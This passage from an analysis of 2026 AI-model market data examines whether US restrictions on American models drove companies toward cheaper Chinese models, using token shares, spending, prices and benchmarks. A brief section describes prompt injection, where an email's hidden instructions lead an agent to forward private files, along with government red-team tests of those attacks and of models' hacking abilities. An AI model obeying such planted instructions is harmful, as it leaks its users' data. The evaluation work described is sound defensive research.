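The share grew by 53.5 percentage points from early 2025 to mid-July 2026. At least 25.5 of those points had come by the week of February 8, when the share was already above 30%, four months before the Commerce Department restricted any model. The restrictions can therefore account for at most 28 points of the growth.

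The 28-point rise in the Chinese share is the most the restrictions could have caused only if the share would otherwise have stayed at 30% or higher. Their effect is the difference between the actual share in July and what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. If new American models and price cuts would otherwise have lowered the Chinese share from 30% to 20% by mid-July, restrictions that kept it at 58% would account for 38 points. Such a large fall seems unlikely given how fast the share had been rising, but American developers did release strong models in those weeks.

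If CNBC's weekly figures are comparable with the later ones, the 46% peak narrows the share just before June 12 to between 30% and 46%, so it rose by 12 to 28 points over the next five weeks. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. Benzinga reports that the share had nearly tripled since mid-January, which puts the January figure at about 19%. At the average pace from mid-January to early June, the share would have risen only about 3 to 6 more points by mid-July. The actual share was therefore about 6 to 25 points above the earlier trend.

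American companies' move to Chinese models sped up that summer, which is the best evidence in the data for critics of the restrictions. However, any new model or price change would also have affected the gap from the trend.

The exact date of the 46% peak is uncertain, but it came between February 8 and CNBC's report in early July, and presumably before the week of the 63% reading. March is plausible because 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese market note, reports that Chinese models first overtook American ones among these companies that month. Overtaking them would have taken close to half of all tokens, unless models from other countries had a large share. If the peak came in March, Chinese models had made about 41 of their 53.5 points of growth long before the restrictions, even if they then lost some of it.

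Benzinga calls 58% a record, which cannot be right if the share was 63% two weeks earlier and both figures cover single weeks. The 58% may be an average over a longer period. The discrepancy hardly affects the timing test, but it is a reason not to read much into a change of a few points.

### Week by week through June

The American companies' figures are too sparse to show what happened around each restriction. *Quantitative Analysis* gives more detailed figures, counting tokens by developer from customers worldwide for the four weeks from June 2. The Chinese column below is the sum of its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

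| Week | What happened | Five Chinese developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | No restriction yet | 66.8% | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| June 9–15 | Fable 5 released on June 9, offline from June 12 | 67.6% | 20.7% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| June 16–22 | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 | 67.2% | 17.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| June 23–29 | GPT-5.6 limited on June 26 | 65.8% | 17.6% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

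Anthropic lost three points after the order. The five Chinese developers together gained nothing and finished June one point below where they started. If customers had abandoned Anthropic for Chinese models in large numbers, the Chinese total should have risen.

Much of GLM-5.2's growth probably came from people who already used another Chinese model. Its share rose from zero to 6.7% in two weeks, while DeepSeek's fell from 28.9% to 22.1% over the month and Tencent's from 13.6% to 10.6%. The blog post concludes that GLM-5.2 took the share Anthropic lost. Some users surely did switch from Anthropic, but the table fits a shift among Chinese models at least as well.

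Anthropic's three-point loss of share also shrinks to 1.5 points when the end of June is compared with the week before it released Fable 5. Its traffic rose between those dates from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole platform grew.

The GPT-5.6 restriction had no visible effect on OpenAI's share, which rose slightly in the week of June 26. Few customers had access to GPT-5.6 that week, so few could have stopped using it, and any reaction to the news would have had only three days to appear before the count ended.

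Commerce lifted the export order on June 30, just after those four weeks. The next reading for American companies, in the first week of July, was 63%, the highest in that series, as Fable 5 returned. Companies that had switched only because they could not get Fable 5 should have begun to switch back that week. The high figure fits a lasting loss of trust better than a temporary loss of access, but cheap new models could explain it just as well. A few large customers starting big automated jobs could also move a single week's share.

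The June tally also has gaps. It counted about 24 trillion tokens in the first week and 29 trillion in the second, while OpenRouter's own totals for roughly the same weeks were 44.6 and 47.1 trillion, according to Digital Today. Its row for Z.ai seems to include only GLM-5.2, since it shows zero for early June, when the older GLM-5.1 was processing about 63 billion tokens a day. Adding GLM-5.1 raises the Chinese share most in the week of June 16, to about 70%, but the share still ends the month about two points lower than it began. The finding that the Chinese share stayed roughly flat is therefore fairly reliable for the traffic in the tally, which was a little over half of the platform's.

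The two OpenRouter series are also in tension. The total includes American companies, so if their use of Chinese models jumped in June while the total stayed flat, everyone else must have used Chinese models less. Perhaps the jump came only in July, or the tally didn't include it. Either way, the numbers give little support to the idea that foreigners, who had more reason to fear another cut-off, led the move to Chinese models. The share for the whole platform was already about 67% before the order, and American companies were catching up with it. A separate series for foreign companies would test this properly.

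### Two Chinese releases in the same summer

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced four days after the export order, is the main rival explanation for what happened in late June. On the gateway of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, the model's daily token volume grew about 27-fold in its first full week and its number of customers about 80-fold. According to Quartz, Vercel's Harpreet Arora told CNBC that no other model had spread as fast on the platform in 2026. These multiples start from a tiny base, so the OpenRouter figures are a better guide to how much the model is used. GLM-5.2 settled at around 300 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter.

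Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 jumped briefly, starting on the day of the announcement. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, it peaked at 345 billion tokens on June 17 and fell to 67 billion by June 19 as GLM-5.2 took over. Either developers tried the old model while waiting for the new one, or their software sent requests to it automatically.

The export order may have made that launch more successful, since Fable 5 was unavailable and newspapers were writing about both events together. Usage figures can't distinguish customers who came for GLM-5.2 itself from those who came because of the order. But GLM-5.2 had 6.7% of the traffic in the late-June OpenRouter tally, which is roughly the most the order could have contributed through that launch.

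Kimi K3 is easier to separate from the restrictions because Moonshot released it on July 16, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Moonshot's app then had more than 930,000 downloads in a week, three times as many as the week before, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Fortune (2026). American downloads rose by 387% to about 86,000. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because of high demand. These figures cover downloads of a consumer app and are separate from Hugging Face's count of model weights.

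The 63% reading came more than a week before K3's release, so K3 cannot explain it, and K3 can explain very little of the 58% reading. The American companies' share did not jump afterwards either. Bloomberg's late-July estimate was only about two points higher. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted on July 18 that companies had already been moving to cheaper Chinese models. The five most used models on OpenRouter that week came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and none came from Moonshot. However, such rankings miss some of K3's influence. The legal technology company Harvey built its new model on K3, so lawyers who use Harvey may be using a Chinese model without its name appearing on any bill.

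### OpenRouter's whole traffic up to November

Chinese models had become the largest group on OpenRouter well before June. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in February that they had overtaken American models in weekly tokens for the first time. By mid-April, Chinese developers had 52% of the top nine suppliers' tokens, up from 15% a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA (2026). Yicai Global counted 30 straight weeks through November 22 in which Chinese models led, so the streak began around the end of April, about six weeks before the export order.

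The Chinese lead widened in the autumn. The September figures below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

| Week | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
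| September 7–13 | 127 trillion tokens | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) |
| October 5–11 | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion (50%) | 19.0 trillion (11%) |
| November 16–22 | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |

The November figures count only the nine most used models, and the earlier ones appear to do the same, which makes them volatile. In the October week, the Chinese total rose by 29 trillion tokens while the whole platform grew by only 6 trillion, probably because Chinese models already in use moved into the top nine.

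OpenRouter's annual report offers a steadier measure, though it groups models by whether their weights are open, not by country. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers are Chinese, and that those seven had 87% of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the period. Together, these figures imply that Chinese models handled roughly two-thirds of all tokens in November.

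That is about the same as in the June tally. *The AI 'death zone' is here*, a commentary by an investor (Minevich, 2026), put the share at more than 60% in August. The counts cover different sets of models, so the share could have risen or fallen by several points without their showing it, but they don't suggest that Chinese models kept gaining share as fast after the restrictions as before.

American models did not regain their old share of tokens, but their total use grew. Closed models, which are mostly American, had 69% of 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, or about 3.7 trillion. A year later they had 22% of 250 trillion, or 55 trillion, roughly fifteen times as many. Chinese models gained share mostly by taking a larger part of new work. American developers may still have lost business, since they might otherwise have won more of that work.

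A later shift occurred on Vercel's gateway, another routing service, where open-weight models passed half of all tokens for the first time in August, reaching 56% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The increase came after the restrictions, but also after the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### Tokens set against money

Businesses were spending far less on Chinese models than those models' token shares suggest. Three sources measure the open-weight share of spending, and the table includes their usage figures where available. One is *2026* (2026), a report on large companies by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Another is *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist.

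| Source | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late November | 78% of tokens | Just over a quarter |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Kharazian, December | No figure | About 1%, not counting models that companies run themselves |

The sources report very different figures because they cover different buyers. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while Ramp's totals include subscriptions such as ChatGPT, which few companies buy through a routing platform. In all of the sources, closed models receive most of the spending. Minevich gives the most striking example, reporting that Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer but received roughly half of the spending.

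Spending on closed models also grew on OpenRouter. From early January to late November, paid tokens on the platform grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. If closed models had taken every dollar in January and kept nearly three-quarters in November, spending on them would still have grown about sixfold. The average price of a million tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14. OpenRouter estimates that 28% of that fall came from users moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% from reusing stored input. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, so the change also affected its own income. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell by around 60% as Chinese models spread.

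Ramp's data are the clearest sign that ordinary American businesses were trying alternatives. In July, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI paid for a model-serving platform, a service that runs open-weight and Chinese models for its customers, up from 4.5% in January. If the rise was steady, roughly four-fifths of it came before the export order. The payments do not show which models these businesses used, and some may have chosen American ones.

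Meanwhile, the leading American developers kept adding customers. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October, and OpenAI's rose from 39.7% to 40.6%, according to Nolan and to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The fastest-growing challenger, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is also American. It gained 2.2 percentage points in October, more than model-serving platforms had gained in six months. Most businesses that pay for a Chinese model therefore probably keep an American one as well. Yasir Atalan, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise cautioned Sataua against seeing the trend as a wholesale migration.

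Fable 5 sold poorly after its return. It made up 11.4% of what Ramp's businesses spent on Anthropic's models in July, although *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Ramp breakdown that puts the share at 8%. Businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol went on general sale only on July 9. Some customers may have stayed away because they feared another order. But Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol, and Kharazian concluded that it had reached the limit of what businesses would pay. Customers who chose Sol instead were still buying an American model, which officials had also held back in June.

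Developers' revenue grew during the restrictions. Willison cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue, usually a month's revenue multiplied by 12, at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, an increase of 38%. OpenAI's rose 35% from the start of July to more than $40 billion in late August, an increase credited largely to GPT-5.6. So neither restriction did obvious financial damage, though both companies might have grown faster without them. The totals also combine American and foreign customers, so losses abroad could go unnoticed.

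Growth slowed later in the year. In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that Anthropic's growth in dollars had stalled in the third quarter, citing the company's amended filing for its share sale. Among Ramp's business customers, spending on OpenAI tokens rose 2.1% in October and spending on Anthropic tokens rose 0.5%. In November, spending on OpenAI tokens fell 6.2%, while spending on Anthropic tokens rose 5.5% and spending across all developers grew 0.6%.

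Falling prices are a simpler explanation for the slowdown than a loss of trust after June, though lost trust could have contributed. The average price that Ramp's businesses paid per token fell by 21% in a single month in the autumn, so they could use more AI without spending more. They were not moving to weaker models, since the most advanced American ones, such as Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. A loss of trust also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI had its worst month almost five months after the government cleared GPT-5.6, while Anthropic, which had faced the harsher restriction, was growing.

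About 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If a few dozen of the largest moved their agents to a Chinese model, revenue would fall sharply but the number of paying businesses would barely change. Lasting substitution would therefore probably appear first in the spending of this 1%.

Chinese models can also cost American developers money without taking their customers. Kharazian compares open models to low-cost airlines, which carry a modest share of passengers but limit what every other airline can charge. On that view, American developers kept their customers in 2026 partly by offering strong models at lower prices, and a 1% share of spending greatly understates the competitive pressure from Chinese models.

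## Price, control and quality as reasons to choose Chinese models

Lindy, Coinbase and Airbnb all mentioned cost when explaining why they use Chinese models, and Airbnb was using one eight months before the June restrictions. Price is therefore the main alternative explanation for the growth of Chinese models, but companies also value being able to download a model and adapt it. Both advantages would matter little if the models were not good enough for the work.

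### What heavy users pay

Developers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. The table uses June list prices from TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026). The last column shows the cost, at those prices, of a job with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) treats as typical for a software agent.

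| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One agent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 66 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | 36 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | 3.7 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | 1.2 cents |

Someone who runs 100 of these jobs a month would save about $62 by moving from GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro, which is hardly worth the trouble. A company whose agents run a million a month would save about $623,000.

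Many companies use both kinds of model. Digital Today reports that Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, sees firms using a cheap open model by default and an American frontier model only when the cheap one fails. If a company tries V4 Pro first and passes a fifth of its jobs on to GPT-5.5, its average cost per job is about 17 cents, down from 66 cents with GPT-5.5 alone. V4 Pro handles 83% of the tokens, but OpenAI gets 78% of the money. This helps explain how Chinese models can lead in tokens while American developers receive most of the spending.

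### What the $4,811 comparison measures

Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, estimates that open Chinese models are "60% to 90% cheaper" than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz. The best-known figures behind such claims come from CNBC's Deirdre Bosa, who puts the cost of Claude at $4,811, ChatGPT at $3,357 and Z.ai's GLM at $544. Shopifreaks summarised her argument in May in *CNBC's Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026).

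Each figure is the total cost of running a model through ten standard evaluations chosen by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, not a subscription price or the cost of an ordinary business task. On these tests, GLM cost 89% less than Claude and 84% less than ChatGPT. DeepSeek ($1,071) and Kimi ($948) cost 68% to 80% less than the two American models, so all the comparisons fall within OpenRouter's range.

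A total bill is more informative than a price list because it reflects both the number of tokens a model uses and their price. But it includes the cost of wrong answers as well as right ones, and these figures are older than Fable 5 and GLM-5.2.

By August the best Chinese models had less of a price advantage. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives newer Artificial Analysis costs of $3.15 for Fable 5, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 86 cents for Kimi K3 and 3 cents for V4 Flash. Kimi K3 therefore cost 54% less than Sol, slightly outside OpenRouter's range. The dollar figures are probably averages per task, because they are far below the May totals, although the article describes them as the cost of the full set of tests.

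Some of the saving comes from accepting a weaker model, whether Chinese or American. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A company leaving Claude to save money could therefore have kept much of the saving by choosing a small American model.

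Failures can also eliminate the saving. PitchBook estimates the cost of a finished job by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/*p* for a model that succeeds with probability *p*. If GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time and V4 Pro 60%, the tokens for each finished job cost 73 cents and 6 cents respectively. But if an employee has to find and clean up each failure, V4 Pro becomes more expensive once a failure takes more than about $1.21 of that person's time. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the simple formula understates the cost of cheap models.

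Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) avoided this problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by comparing costs only on hacking tasks that both models in each pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Chinese models are much cheaper for work they can do reliably, which is most likely to be routine business tasks.

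### What companies said about switching

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Stated reason | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen for customer support | "Fast and cheap", and good | October 2025 |
| Cursor, owned by Anysphere | Coding | None in coverage of the House inquiry | Under inquiry from April 2026 |
| Lindy | All requests moved from Claude to DeepSeek | "10x cheaper" | June 2026 |
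| Coinbase | Switching some use to Chinese models | Lower costs | July 2026 |
| DoorDash | 25 model families in use | Lower cost, for routine analytics | Disclosed in 2026 |

Lindy, a San Francisco startup that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, is the clearest case of a company choosing Chinese models for their price. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Anthropic had become the company's largest expense, "like, more than payroll" for over two dozen employees. Crivello called the move to Chinese models "a very, very simple business decision". The export order came the same month, but Crivello did not give it as a reason.

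Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The remark helped prompt an inquiry by two Republican-led House committees, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that on April 29, six weeks before the export order, the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models.

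The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were why businesses were adopting Chinese models. The committees' chairmen regard these models as a security threat, which makes their acceptance that businesses have sound commercial reasons for using them somewhat more credible.

The committees also got details that the companies had not advertised. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, and that one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. The 25 model families it deployed had each cost at least $5,000 to run, but neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

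Other companies decided the savings were not worth it. Jon Gordner of the startup Comment.io told NPR that a cheaper model makes no sense "if we have to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes". His company also gets heavy discounts on American subscriptions, and he expects to look at Chinese models when those discounts end. Rajeev Singh, who runs the software company Smartsheet, told IT Brew that his company still favours frontier models because it needs to get products to customers quickly.

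None of the companies in the table gave American restrictions as its reason for choosing Chinese models. This is imperfect evidence, since a business may not want to criticise officials in public, but cost alone would be enough to explain these decisions.

### What a company can do with a downloaded model

A company that downloads a model can fine-tune it and keep using the same version indefinitely. Airbnb fine-tuned a version of Qwen that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told IT Brew that open models could also respond faster and would avoid the risk of relying on a lab that might launch a competing product.

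To get this control, companies have to choose a model, test it and find somewhere to run it, and the initial cost can be high even though the download is free. Licences also differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, while TechInformed reports that Moonshot chose a custom licence for Kimi K3. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

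The data risk depends mainly on who runs the model. In Fortune (2026), Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, warned that startups using cheap Chinese models could expose their code and customers' data "to foreign surveillance". That is a serious concern when a company sends requests to servers in China, but much less of one for Lindy, which used an American provider to keep its data in the United States.

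Using an American host for a Chinese model only determines where the data goes first. The host can still suffer a breach, and an attacker can still trick an agent into leaking data, for example by sending it an email with hidden instructions to forward private files. American models have this weakness too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI developed attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

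Hosting cannot change what a model learned in training either, so a model might give politically slanted answers or write insecure code wherever it runs. Nowlan was not very worried about political slant in SmartBear's technical tasks, such as deciding which software tool to use next. It would matter more in a product that answers customers' questions about the news.

### How good the Chinese models are

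CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released. Its results against American models varied greatly by task. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
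| Fixing reported problems in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

A company loses little quality by choosing GLM-5.2 to answer science questions, but much more by choosing it for an agent that rewrites large programs. CAISI wrote the rewriting test itself and has not published it, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers. The large gap on that test is therefore more convincing than the near ties on public tests.

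Security companies had rated GLM-5.2 more favourably in June. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Graphistry and Semgrep found that it performed on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. CAISI tested a later step, building a working attack once a flaw is known, so GLM-5.2 could be good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them.

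CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. A security researcher may find a weaker model that does the work more useful than a stronger one that refuses, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's requests in ten attack-building tasks.

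Kimi K3, released in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos was the first to finish. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. On 41 known browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. The assessment covered only hacking, so it does not contradict Kimi K3's strong results in website coding.

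Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside evidence followed in September. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee report that an American frontier developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without human help. That developer competes with Z.ai, but the committees also report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

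### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding the American model that a Chinese one matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI rated its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the lag averaged seven months since 2023, a figure cited in congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026).

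| Estimate, 2026 | Lag | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January | 7 months on average | General capability |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring | About 8 months | Combined score across several subjects |
| Dario Amodei, May | 6 to 12 months | The most dangerous cyber abilities |
| David Sacks, June | 6 to 9 months | None specified |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | Software, science, mathematics and hacking |
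| UK AISI, July | 4 to 7 months | Separate hacking tasks and long simulated attacks |

Sacks's figure agrees well with CAISI's overall results. Amodei's looks too long for the hacking skills that evaluators measured in the summer. The British institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in models released between January and September 2025, so the gap was shrinking. However, it warned that its July result was not a forecast of whether open models would soon match the big jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If the September finding is right, GLM-5.3, an open model, matched Mythos about five months after Anthropic announced it.

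Chinese models' lag behind American ones can be shorter for buyers than for laboratories. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. That was less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only about 11 weeks after ordinary customers first got a model of that class, Fable 5. Any delay to an American release, whether by the government or the developer, shortens the period in which customers can buy something better than a Chinese model.

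### Whether restrictions strengthen these motives

Restrictions probably have little effect on the price gap. GPT-5.5 costs 18 times as much as V4 Pro for the same agent job, and a review lasting a few weeks cannot explain that difference.

The effect on quality is more plausible in security work. When officials or developers limit the strongest hacking functions to selected organisations, everyone else has to compare Chinese models with American ones that refuse some requests. A security team without that access might choose GLM-5.3 even if an unrestricted American model would be better. Many of those refusals come from the companies' own policies, though, so ending government review would remove only part of this incentive.

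Restrictions could most directly increase demand for control, since a downloaded model would keep working through a shutdown. UK AISI lists this as a benefit of open-weight models, calling them a base "that providers can't change or deprecate". The value of a downloaded backup depends on how likely a shutdown seems. Suppose a company would lose $20,000 a day without its main model. A shutdown as long as Fable 5's 19 days would cost it $380,000. If the company puts the chance of such a shutdown at 1% a year, its expected annual loss is $3,800, and a backup that costs $25,000 a year isn't worth buying. At 10%, the expected loss is $38,000, and the backup is worth buying.

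The June order probably raised many companies' estimates of that chance. Quartz reports that the dispute left many businesses looking for alternatives. But a backup can also be American. Tanium, a cybersecurity company, was evaluating Inkling, an open model from the American startup Thinking Machines, and found it as good as closed models on some tasks. Tanium's technology chief, Harman Kaur, told IT Brew that Chinese models tend to perform better but was unsure about offering them to customers.

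A backup also processes few tokens unless the main model fails. If companies had mainly wanted insurance, downloads and small tests would have grown much more than daily use. The large token counts suggest that Chinese models are doing regular work, which price explains better than insurance does. The insurance motive may still matter at the start, since a company that has set up a backup can easily begin using it for routine jobs.

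Singh told IT Brew that most software vendors are probably considering open models as protection against changes in frontier developers' prices. A company with that concern would want a backup even if Washington promised never to suspend another model.

### Chinese supply is not guaranteed either

Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models in July, and Chinese developers can also hold models back. Z.ai planned to keep GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks of safety work and at first let only selected partners use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

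If a downloaded copy was six months behind the best American model when supply stopped, it would be about a year behind six months later. Its owner could fine-tune it for particular tasks but would need another supplier to keep up with general progress.

DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS. A company in that position would be protected from an American shutdown but exposed to a Chinese one, unless it kept a replacement ready, either a model from a third country or an American one it could run itself.

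## Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

American officials could also block access to Chinese models. The Trump administration considered restricting them in 2025 and again in July 2026, and both times it dropped the broadest plans. In early December, American companies could still download, host and use Chinese models, but parts of the federal government could not.

### Two rounds of plans

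Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four plans from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about Chinese developers, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
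- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to secure technology supply chains.

According to Axios, officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. The account relies on unnamed people close to the administration, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to questions.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), citing Reuters, dates the approval to 2025. Diplomacy may explain the delay better than a dislike of AI regulation, which would not explain why officials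 also held off on listing a memory chipmaker.

Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models within days of its release on July 16. By then, Sriram Krishnan and other opponents of restrictions had left the White House. According to a New York Times report from early August, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick had spent weeks debating how far to go. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration shelved these options for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials also expected no tough measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September, so the visit may have influenced the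 decision as much as the lobbying did.

No general ban was imposed in the autumn. By mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

In November the Commerce Department targeted chips instead. A rule issued on November 16 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). The trade truce between the two countries did not prevent the rule, which was issued the day Trump left for a trip to Asia where he expected to meet Xi. On November 24 the department added Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, to the Entity List on suspicion of diverting AI chips to China. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted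 chips and plans to fight the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures could slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't stop an American company from running the version of Qwen it already has.

### What each measure could do about a downloaded copy

Thousands of companies have already copied the weights of Chinese models, so officials cannot recall them and can only restrict what Americans do with them. The proposals differ in which Americans they would restrict.

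| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a copy already in use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporters to the listed developer | None directly | Z.ai is listed; officials held back DeepSeek's listing |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Small, unless the licence requires a contract | Discussed in July, then shelved |
| Security advisory | Nobody | Makes cautious companies reconsider | Dropped in 2025; agencies issued one on distillation in September 2026 |
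| Liability for hosts | Companies that host the model | Hosts might withdraw it | Dropped in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rule | American hosts, and possibly users | Could make hosting it illegal | Drafted in 2025 but never issued |
| Procurement limits | Agencies and their suppliers | Removal from government systems | Partly in force |

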